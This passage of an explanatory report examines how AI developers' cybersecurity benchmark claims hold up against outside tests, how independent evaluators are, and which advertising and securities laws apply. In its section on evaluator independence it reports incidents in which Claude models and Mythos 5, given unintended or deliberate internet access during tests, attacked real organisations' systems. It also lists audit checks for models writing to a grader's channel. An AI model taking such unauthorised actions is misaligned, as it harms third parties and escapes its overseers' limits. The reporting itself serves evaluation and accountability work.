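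Two of those three near-successes came from GPT-5.4 on the FreeBSD file, where it had eight tries. If its true rate is one in four, ten tries would produce at least one good lead about 94% of the time. But seven or eight of the ten reports would point somewhere else, and somebody would have to check them. Semgrep notes that running a cheap model repeatedly can still make financial sense, though that depends on how much the checking costs.

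The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. All three models from the big American developers identified the type of bug in the FreeBSD function, which supports Fort's claim about that flaw. They still did poorly on the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep split it into three parts, and only four of 40 runs mentioned all three. In at least one of those four, the model then classified the code as safe. The part they nearly always missed appears to be the wraparound, which Fort's hint had revealed.

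Semgrep's experiment didn't include Mythos Preview, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown how often that model would find these two flaws in eight tries at the same files. Semgrep also found that AI works better after conventional software has picked out the suspicious code. The company says it was pleased with this result because it sells such software.

Fort's later reply, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, relies on AISLE's record rather than on small models. It compares public CVE credits on software that both AISLE and Anthropic had searched. In FreeBSD, each company had three, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been fixed. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one. Anthropic's credit was for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

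These credits are better evidence than the experiment, because the software's maintainers confirmed the flaws. But they aren't a controlled comparison, because AISLE had been running its system on live software since mid-2025 and nobody outside Anthropic knows how hard Anthropic searched OpenSSL. Anthropic may also have had findings that weren't yet public. The credits reflect the work of AISLE's whole system and staff, so they don't show that a company could get the same results from a cheap model alone.

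AI could find serious, long-hidden flaws before Mythos Preview came out. Across three OpenSSL releases from September 2025 to April 2026, AISLE received credit for 20 of the 23 new vulnerabilities. Based on other evidence, Epoch AI also thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

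The claim that only a restricted model could find such flaws is therefore wrong. The narrower claim about building exploits held up better in April and May. Fort says AISLE doesn't match Mythos at writing exploits, and on ExploitBench even GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on only one or two flaws. Fort argues that this gap matters little to defenders, who can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But Anthropic said it was worried about attackers, who do need exploits, so his argument doesn't undermine the case for the restriction.

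### What did early users get out of the models?

XBOW, an automated penetration-testing company, had ten of its experts try Mythos Preview before the launch. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) gives one of the few outside comparisons of different models running in the same system. XBOW used open-source web applications, each fixed at a version with a known flaw, and counted a success only when the model proved it could exploit that flaw.

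In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview missed 58 flaws for every 100 that Claude Opus 4.6 missed, or 45 when both models could also read the source code. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. XBOW's testers also found real bugs in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with fewer false alarms than before. Mythos Preview found real flaws in the V8 sandbox, where earlier approaches had produced many reports but no real flaws.

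Ziegler was less impressed with the model's judgment. It sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, and it rejected some real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. XBOW also asked models whether a given script was safe to run against a customer's website. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, so the fair comparison is with Opus.

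Cost also affects the comparison. Mythos Preview was about five times as expensive as an Opus model, and XBOW estimated that another model with more time could reach higher accuracy for less money. Ziegler thinks letting GPT-5.5 run for longer is often the better choice. Mythos Preview may still be worth its price on hard targets such as V8, where extra time hadn't helped the older models.

Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner in Project Glasswing, used the models on its own products. *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) reports that a scan of more than 130 products led to 26 CVEs covering 75 issues. The company normally publishes fewer than five a month. Klarich, the company's chief product officer, wrote that the models were probably even better at finding flaws than the company had first thought.

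The headline of Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 75 issues with the five to ten that the company usually finds in a month. This comparison exaggerates the models' contribution because the company doesn't scan its entire product range in a typical month. The company used Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together, and its totals don't show which model found which issues. Klarich told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different flaws.

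About 30% of the findings were false alarms. If that rate applies to the whole scan, it produced about 32 false alarms alongside the 75 real issues, few enough for a large security company to check easily. But the rate varied widely with how much the staff told the models about the software, and the company had spent what Klarich called "a tremendous amount of time" on its harness. A customer who runs a model without a harness on unfamiliar code would likely get a higher rate of false alarms.

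Other large companies had similar experiences. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Microsoft's multi-model system found 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Cisco, whose executive praised Claude in Anthropic's draft sales page, warns in its published guidance on using such models that they produce plausible claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco got better results by making the models state their claims in a checkable form and then check them.

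Epoch AI's CVE counts also provide some evidence from outside the companies' own reports. Across 21 notable organisations, high and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Of this evidence, only XBOW's comparison separates the effect of a better model from that of a bigger search. There is good evidence that the models help defenders, but outside of work on source code and exploits, there isn't good evidence that Mythos Preview in particular made the difference.

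### Kimi K3: strong at coding, weaker at attack

Outside tests can also show that a model is less capable than its developer's results suggest. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI compares the model with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others on dozens of tests. None is a dedicated hacking test, so readers have to guess the model's hacking skill from its coding scores, which are close to the best. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works by typing commands, Kimi K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.8 for Sol and 88.0 for Fable 5.

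Moonshot's in-house coding test includes some security tasks. Kimi K3 scored 72.9 on it and Sol scored 64.8, but Moonshot discloses that OpenAI's cyber safeguards intervened in ten of Sol's 80 tasks. If those ten were counted as failures and Sol would otherwise have solved them all, it would have scored about 77, ahead of Kimi K3. Sol's lower score may therefore reflect its safeguards more than its ability.

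The joint British and American assessment found a much wider gap on attack tasks. The best of the American models, which were tested with their safeguards off, achieved code execution on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Claude Opus 4.6 had managed in April. UK AISI and CAISI describe the results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

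A second outside test gives a similar ranking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first downloadable model Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, but that it solved none in the harder FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges.

Moonshot hadn't claimed that Kimi K3 was among the best models at hacking, so the testers had no such claim to refute. But they showed that buyers can't safely infer a model's hacking skill from its coding scores, even when those scores match those of the leading models.

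Anthropic was right to expect these abilities to spread soon, and its partners had a head start of only a few months. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model known to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two slightly older downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the downloadable models because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

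### Results that outsiders can check for themselves

Some of Anthropic's later claims required much less trust because Anthropic published the evidence with them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

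Strength in this sense is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits cuts that to about 2^64 steps, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Few outside checks are as convincing, since the designers had the expertise to find a mistake in the attack and a strong reason to look for one. They could check the argument itself without access to the model or a description of its harness.

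The attack is weaker evidence of how reliable the model is. It took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and one success doesn't show how often similar projects fail. Outsiders also can't tell from a correct attack how much came from the model and how much from the researcher. The attack put no customers at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK.

In November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of mathematical methods behind much of the new quantum-resistant encryption. One paper presents an attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs are correct, and others can confirm this without relying on Anthropic.

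A correct proof still leaves open how much danger the attack poses in practice. The attack is a method for a future quantum computer, and it solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially. One example of such growth is n^(log₂ n). For a problem of size 1,024, this comes to 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for an exponential method that takes 2^n. That is an enormous improvement, yet 2^100 steps would still be far out of reach. (The figures illustrate the type of growth and aren't the actual cost of Anthropic's attack.)

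Outside cryptographers therefore had to judge whether the result threatens systems that people use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an expert panel, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

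## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Cryptographers could check the HAWK attack by reading it, but an evaluator checking a model's test score usually needs access to the model, and often the developer's permission and help. Evaluators described as independent therefore depend on developers to very different degrees.

An outside evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who grants access to the model, who chooses the tasks, who runs the model, who sees the transcripts (the step-by-step records of each run), and who can publish without permission. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it used public money and ran the tests itself, but it had received an early, weaker version of the model.

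| | Government institutes | Irregular | Anthropic's six review firms | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Leaderboard sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Developers and investors | Anthropic | Academics, with developer credits for ExploitBench | The site's owner |
| Who grants access? | The developer, before release | The developer | Anthropic supplies the findings | The developer, for Mythos Preview | Often nobody, if the model is on sale |
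| Who chooses the tasks? | The institute | Irregular, sometimes with the developer | Anthropic chooses what to send | The academics | The site |
| Who runs the model? | The institute | Irregular or the developer | Anthropic | The academics, but Anthropic for most Claude models | The site, or the developer if the site copies scores |
| Who sees the transcripts? | The institute | Irregular and the developer | Anthropic; the firms get reports | The academics, and for some models the public | Whoever ran the model |
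| Who can publish? | The institute, under its own name | Irregular, on contract terms that aren't public | Anthropic publishes the totals | The academics | The site |

Government institutes are the most independent evaluators, although they need developers for early access. AISI has also published awkward results about its own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

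The six firms that review Anthropic's vulnerability findings have much less freedom, because Anthropic decides what they see. It does record their severity ratings separately from Claude's. If a firm later revises a rating, Anthropic (2026) shows both the new and original ratings, so changes are harder to hide. But Claude rates each finding before any firm reviews it, and a reviewer who knows that rating may be influenced by it.

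### A tester that rivals share

Irregular is the contracted tester named most often in developers' cyber results. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. Irregular reports $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. The company also builds defences for AI systems and works with the UK government on testing models, so the table's government and commercial columns overlap a little.

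A company with a few very large customers has a reason to keep them happy. *Partnering with Irregular*, published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, presents "embedding directly" with the developers as an advantage. This probably does improve the tests, since Irregular can see models before release, but it also makes it harder for Irregular to fall out with a developer.

Irregular has reasons to be honest too. Its customers compete with each other, and a tester that flattered one would be of little use to the rest. It has also published results that would not help a sales pitch, such as GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on evasion and its failure against fully hardened targets.

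Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest account of how AI companies and outside evaluators divide the work. It describes capture-the-flag tests in which Irregular supplied the environment and the fictional target, while Anthropic wrote the prompt, telling Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

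In one of those tests, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. The earliest incidents were in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic found it by searching 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

Anthropic writes that outside partners provide "independent, third-party assessments of our models". In this case, Anthropic did part of the assessment itself, and both it and its partner missed the same fault for months. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. When three developers use the same tester, one bad setting can affect the results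 of all three, so agreement between their system cards is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different testers. None of this suggests that Irregular favoured any developer.

Developers also pay for evaluations through a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. Because six rivals contribute, any one developer should find it hard to buy a good result, but all six would benefit from tests that made the industry look careful.

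### Who ran the ExploitBench trials?

ExploitBench should be a good example of academic independence because two researchers designed it and anyone can download the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* quotes Brumley calling it "the first independent benchmark" of its kind.

The published accounts disagree about who ran Anthropic's models. In the preprint, Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided usage credits but had "no involvement in the measurements themselves". However, on the benchmark's website, *Real exploitation is a ladder*, they write that they had no access to Mythos. They say Anthropic ran its own models on its own computers, using the benchmark's harness and grader, and sent them the files. Cheng and colleagues give the same account from Anthropic's side, and add that Anthropic ran every Claude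 model in the test this way.

Two of the three accounts, including Anthropic's own, therefore agree, and the preprint's statement appears to be wrong. Anyone who read only the preprint would think that outsiders had run Mythos Preview. The leaderboard also appears to compare Claude models that Anthropic ran with competitors' models that the academics ran.

Lee and Brumley could have tested this difference, because they belonged to Anthropic's programme for vetted security researchers and Claude Opus 4.7 was already on sale. If they had retested a few flaws with Opus 4.7 and got the same results as Anthropic, readers would have had more reason to trust the Mythos Preview runs.

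Brumley has another interest in the benchmark. His employer, Bugcrowd, sells training environments that teach models to find and exploit flaws, and already supplies some leading AI labs. When it announced the benchmark, Bugcrowd wrote, "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." Bugcrowd therefore has a reason to want developers to care about the benchmark, but no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, which also gave credits.

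### What the returned files can show

Lee and Brumley audited the files from Anthropic, reproduced the results and checked them by hand. This was a serious check because they could run Anthropic's exploits against a fresh copy of V8, which would have exposed a false claim of success.

Their audit software also searches each transcript for signs of trouble, such as:

- attempts to write to the grader's private output channel
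- use of files outside the permitted area
- refusals
- a provider that quietly answers with a different model from the one requested

That last check is weaker for Mythos Preview because Anthropic was both the developer and the provider. Nobody else can repeat the audit in full, since Lee and Brumley have released only the transcripts for the public models.

Outside evaluators also can't tell from a folder of transcripts whether the developer left out any runs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of exploiting a certain flaw in each run. In three runs, it has a 66% chance of at least one success. If the developer made five runs and sent the best three, the chance that the folder contains a success would rise to 83%, even though every transcript in it would be genuine.

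The ExploitBench data included five runs per flaw for the Claude models, but the main results use only three. Lee and Brumley disclose that they took the three lowest run numbers and kept the other two as a reliability check. This fixed rule prevents them from picking the best runs afterwards. Anthropic could still have done other runs that it never sent them, though there is no sign that it did.

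Hidden runs are also a poor explanation for a lead this large. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it in one of its 123 standard runs. A model with GPT-5.5's success rate on every flaw would need about 71 runs per flaw, or roughly 2,900 in total, to match Mythos Preview's result on average.

A developer can also omit transcripts by accident. Anthropic's July search for internet incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the runs in August because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. If Anthropic could overlook some of its own runs during an urgent internal review, an outside researcher who receives a folder of transcripts has little chance of noticing that some are missing.

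### ExploitGym and its authors from three developers

ExploitGym is more open about its ties to industry. Of its 16 authors, two work at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and three at Google. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the academics developed the design and methods, while the industry partners commented on the design, arranged access and helped with some of the experiments. Because the three companies compete, each had a reason to object to a test that favoured another.

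Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude as the only judge. Mythos Preview had its extra instruction file in these trials. For the other models, Wang and colleagues used two judges, one built on Claude and one on GPT-5.5. The two disagreed on 19 of 313 exploits, and humans settled those cases. Anthropic's trials were therefore checked less rigorously, though this probably made little difference to the result.

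The six-hour runs, in which Mythos Preview kept improving, may have done more to shape readers' impressions. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues allowed the extra time only for the two models that Anthropic ran. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks in the two-hour test, compared with 24% for Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 might have gained even more from the extra hours.

The paper does include a result unfavorable to Anthropic, however. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited only 12, and Wang and colleagues call kernel exploits an especially important sign of advanced skill.

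### One set of runs, several websites

When the same ranking appears in three places, fewer than three groups may have tested the models. Epoch AI, for example, takes its ExploitBench figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard. It also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym in its combined index, which therefore includes tests that Anthropic ran itself.

Some sites only republish scores that developers report. The ExploitBench ranking on LLM Stats contained one model, Claude Fable 5, with a score of 0.780. The site correctly labelled the score as self-reported and listed no verified results, but it described the score as the share of challenges in which the model "captures the target". On the benchmark's own leaderboard, the percentage is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model reached. Mythos Preview scored 68% there but fully exploited only 18 of 41 flaws (44%), so a reader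 who trusted the description on LLM Stats would greatly overestimate Claude Fable 5.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a benchmark's independence was about FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished math problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

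At about the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the FrontierMath paper. It gave more details in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the connection. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for about 50 whose solutions Epoch AI withheld for its own checks. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It also said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness.

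In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, lower than the result OpenAI had announced in December. The difference isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. But for weeks, readers didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the questions, held most of the answers, and had run the model itself to get the December result.

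Epoch AI's later conduct was much better, since it published a lower score for its funder's model and now discloses the relationship. The episode is also a reason to read the funding notes of cyber benchmarks, where exploit code is the equivalent of worked solutions. A developer that has seen a private test in advance can benefit without training on it, by learning which skills it tests and working on those.

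### Perfect scores in a test without scores

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has evaluated commercial security products since 2018. It chooses the tasks and runs the tests itself. Its staff imitate the methods of a known group of hackers, step by step, and record what each product detects. The vendors pay to take part. MITRE publishes the detailed results but gives no overall scores and names no winner.

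The vendors supplied the scores themselves. After the 2023 round, CrowdStrike advertised 100% protection, visibility and analytic detection, and Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% protection and detection. Several companies could claim a perfect result from the same round because each chose what to count. One could count any record of the attacker's action as a detection, while another could count only alerts that explained the action. Vendors could also choose whether to count detections that arrived late or that appeared only after they had changed their product's settings during the test.

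A security team couldn't tell these products apart from the advertisements alone. A product that raises an alert about everything would also detect every attack, but MITRE began to measure false alarms in the 2024 round, which made a perfect record harder to get.

In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks decided not to take part in MITRE's test, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers. That may be true, since preparing for the test takes a lot of engineers' time. The number of participants fell from 19 to 11, and customers lost the chance to compare three of the largest vendors with the rest. MITRE controlled the test and what it published, but not the vendors' advertisements or whether they took part.

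### Why testers still need developers

Some tests would be worse if evaluators had no help from developers. No outsider could have run ExploitBench on Mythos Preview in April 2026 without Anthropic's help, because the model wasn't on sale. Even a researcher who bought access to GPT-5.5 would have needed OpenAI's help with ExploitGym, because OpenAI's usual filters blocked all of the model's attempts. Without that help, the researcher would have measured the filters and learned almost nothing about the model.

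If anyone can download a model, outside evaluators can test it without asking the developer for access, as AISI, CAISI and Irregular could with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In practice, the strongest closed models either get an outside test that depends on the developer in some way or get no outside test until after release.

Companies often also limit how long outside evaluators can test a model. When the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they warned that their time and resources were limited. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, which it called a relatively short time. It said it had used only simple harnesses and expected that more effort would get better performance out of the models.

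A short test is therefore more likely to miss an ability than to falsely detect one. If outside evaluators find in three weeks that a model can attack a company network, the short testing period doesn't weaken that finding, but if they find no sign of the ability, they may only have run out of time.

Permission to publish can matter even more than time. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and said that none of its other published reports had this condition. A developer has good reasons to check a draft, such as removing trade secrets or details that would help attackers. But if the developer can also block the conclusions, readers may see only the reports it approves.

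Anthropic offered METR better terms for its review of the internet incidents. It planned to give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models, so that METR could try things Anthropic hadn't thought of. Anthropic made the offer voluntarily, after an embarrassing discovery. Schneier and Lie argue on Schneier on Security that decisions about releasing such models are "more than one company's responsibility", and they call for much more data sharing and internationally coordinated frameworks. Under such a system, a tester's access would depend less on the goodwill of the company it was testing.

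## Which laws and standards apply to an exaggerated claim?

Outside testers can expose an exaggerated claim, but they can't make a developer withdraw it, as regulators and courts sometimes can. The rules most likely to cover a sales page are old ones about advertising and selling shares. The newer AI laws are mainly about safety, so they apply to a cybersecurity score only when a developer uses it to say how dangerous a model is.

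| Rule | In effect since | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive advertising (section 5 of the FTC Act) | 1938 | Federal Trade Commission |
| US ban on misleading investors (Rule 10b-5) | 1942 | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
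| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 (voluntary) | European Commission, through the Act |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 (voluntary for developers) | No one can force a developer to take part |

### 98% in the advertisement, 53% in the test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in the United States. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises a number before running the test has broken the rule even if the number is right. The evidence a company needs depends on factors including the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts in the field would expect. If the company cites a particular kind of proof in the advertisement, it must have at least that proof.

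The FTC applied this rule to an AI accuracy score in 2025. Workado sold a tool that was meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found an accuracy of just 53%, when a coin toss would score 50% on average.

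Workado said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing. So even if the tool had been 98% accurate on student essays, Workado would have had no basis for advertising that figure to someone checking a blog. Anthropic's sales page has a similar problem because it presents results from one browser component as "full system control".

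The FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence. Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

### What if every number in the chart is true?

The FTC alleged that Workado's number was wrong, so the Workado order doesn't show how the FTC would treat a chart that is accurate but selective. The FTC generally considers the overall impression that an advertisement makes on a reasonable member of its audience, and an advertiser can deceive people by leaving out something important.

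Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes a chart of the three that its model won. The chart is probably lawful if its heading is "Results on three benchmarks". But if the heading is "The best model for finding flaws", the developer also needs evidence for that claim, and the seven unpublished losses are evidence against it.

Anthropic's caption that only Mythos Preview passed the top tier of ExploitBench would be harder to defend. The claim is objective, and Anthropic's researchers had reported that another model achieved code execution on two of the 41 flaws. The FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim matters to buyers. Anthropic could reply that the model would have sold just as well with the true figures because its lead was so large.

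Microsoft's claim to be "beating Mythos, Gemini and GPT" is harder to judge. Its chart used the generous any-crash score. The text mentioned this, but the stricter scores were at the end of the post. The FTC expects a qualification to be clear and close to the claim. Vague praise, such as OpenAI's "leading cyber reasoning", is usually legally safe because nobody can test it.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will likely require information about how a company tested and trained its model. For a cybersecurity score, that would plausibly include the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The FTC can also demand a company's internal records, so it could find unpublished test runs that an outside researcher wouldn't see.

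### Business buyers have less protection

Most customers for cyber models are companies, and the FTC can act on their behalf too. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-based security scanners to schools and other institutions. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement gave some of the schools the right to cancel their contracts.

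A bank with its own security department would have a weaker complaint, because the FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on the intended audience, and one can reasonably expect a security engineer to look up what "any crash" means. State consumer laws may not help a large buyer either. Texas's main consumer-protection statute, for example, excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more.

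The Lanham Act, a federal law, also lets a company sue a rival over false advertising that harms its business. OpenAI would have had a plausible argument against Anthropic's caption, but it would have needed to show that it lost sales because of the caption. Suing would also have invited Anthropic to examine OpenAI's charts in the same way.

The remaining option is contract law. A seller's factual statement can become a warranty, a binding promise about the product, if it forms part of the deal. But commercial software contracts often disclaim warranties, cap damages and state that the written agreement replaces everything the seller said earlier. A buyer could sign such a contract because of a benchmark chart and later find that the chart isn't part of the agreement.

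A buyer relying on a score should therefore ask the vendor to put it in the contract, along with the model version, harness, number of attempts, safeguards and scoring rule. Someone can check a promise of "86.3% on CyberGym with one chosen attempt per task", but not a promise that the model "beats Mythos". The vendor may refuse for good reasons, such as frequent model updates. A target based on the buyer's own trial would usually be more useful than either promise.

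### Misleading investors

Securities law applies when an exaggerated claim could affect the price of shares. Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also bans half-truths, which are statements that mislead by omitting a material fact.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule. A developer therefore doesn't break it just by never mentioning its CyberGym score to investors, but it might if it tells them its model leads the field in cybersecurity while withholding several poor results.

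Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. They don't have to show this for a false statement in a share offering's registration document once the document has taken effect. That rule, which is stricter on companies, has covered Anthropic since it went public in November. Even so, a lead of 1.8 points on one benchmark is unlikely to be material for a company that sells AI for many purposes, though a false claim that only its model could do some valuable kind of work might be.

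The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has taken action against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but according to the SEC, people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A developer would run a similar risk if it told investors that a model had found a security flaw on its own when its staff had guided the search.

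### California: false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals more directly with what system cards cover. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results before releasing a new model, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

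SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to the larger developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns more than ten times that amount each year from the 119 smallest of its customers that pay at least $100,000 a year.

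The ban in SB 53 covers only some cybersecurity claims. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the law mainly covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. It probably wouldn't apply to a misleading sales chart about browser exploits, but it could apply to a false statement in a system card that a model can't attack critical infrastructure by itself. SB 53 is therefore more useful against developers that understate a model's danger than against those that overstate its skill.

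### Europe: documented tests and outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can request the documentation, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that breaks these rules or gives it misleading information up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

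The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess, and calls for evaluations rigorous enough for others to reproduce. It also requires qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for such evaluators and found none. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers send their full reports to the Commission but only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to deal with the risks, so customers in the EU may see no more of the evidence than customers in the US.

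The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising is better suited to selective charts, and it protects businesses as well as consumers. It allows a company to compare its product with a rival's only if the comparison is objective and uses features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A chart that shows only three wins from ten tests would be hard to call representative. National courts and authorities apply the directive, so the outcome may vary by country.

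### The US tests due on 1 August

In June 2026 the US government set out to build a cyber test of its own. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June, gave three departments 60 days, or until 1 August. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to produce two things:

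- a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model"
- a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help select the "trusted partners" who get it next

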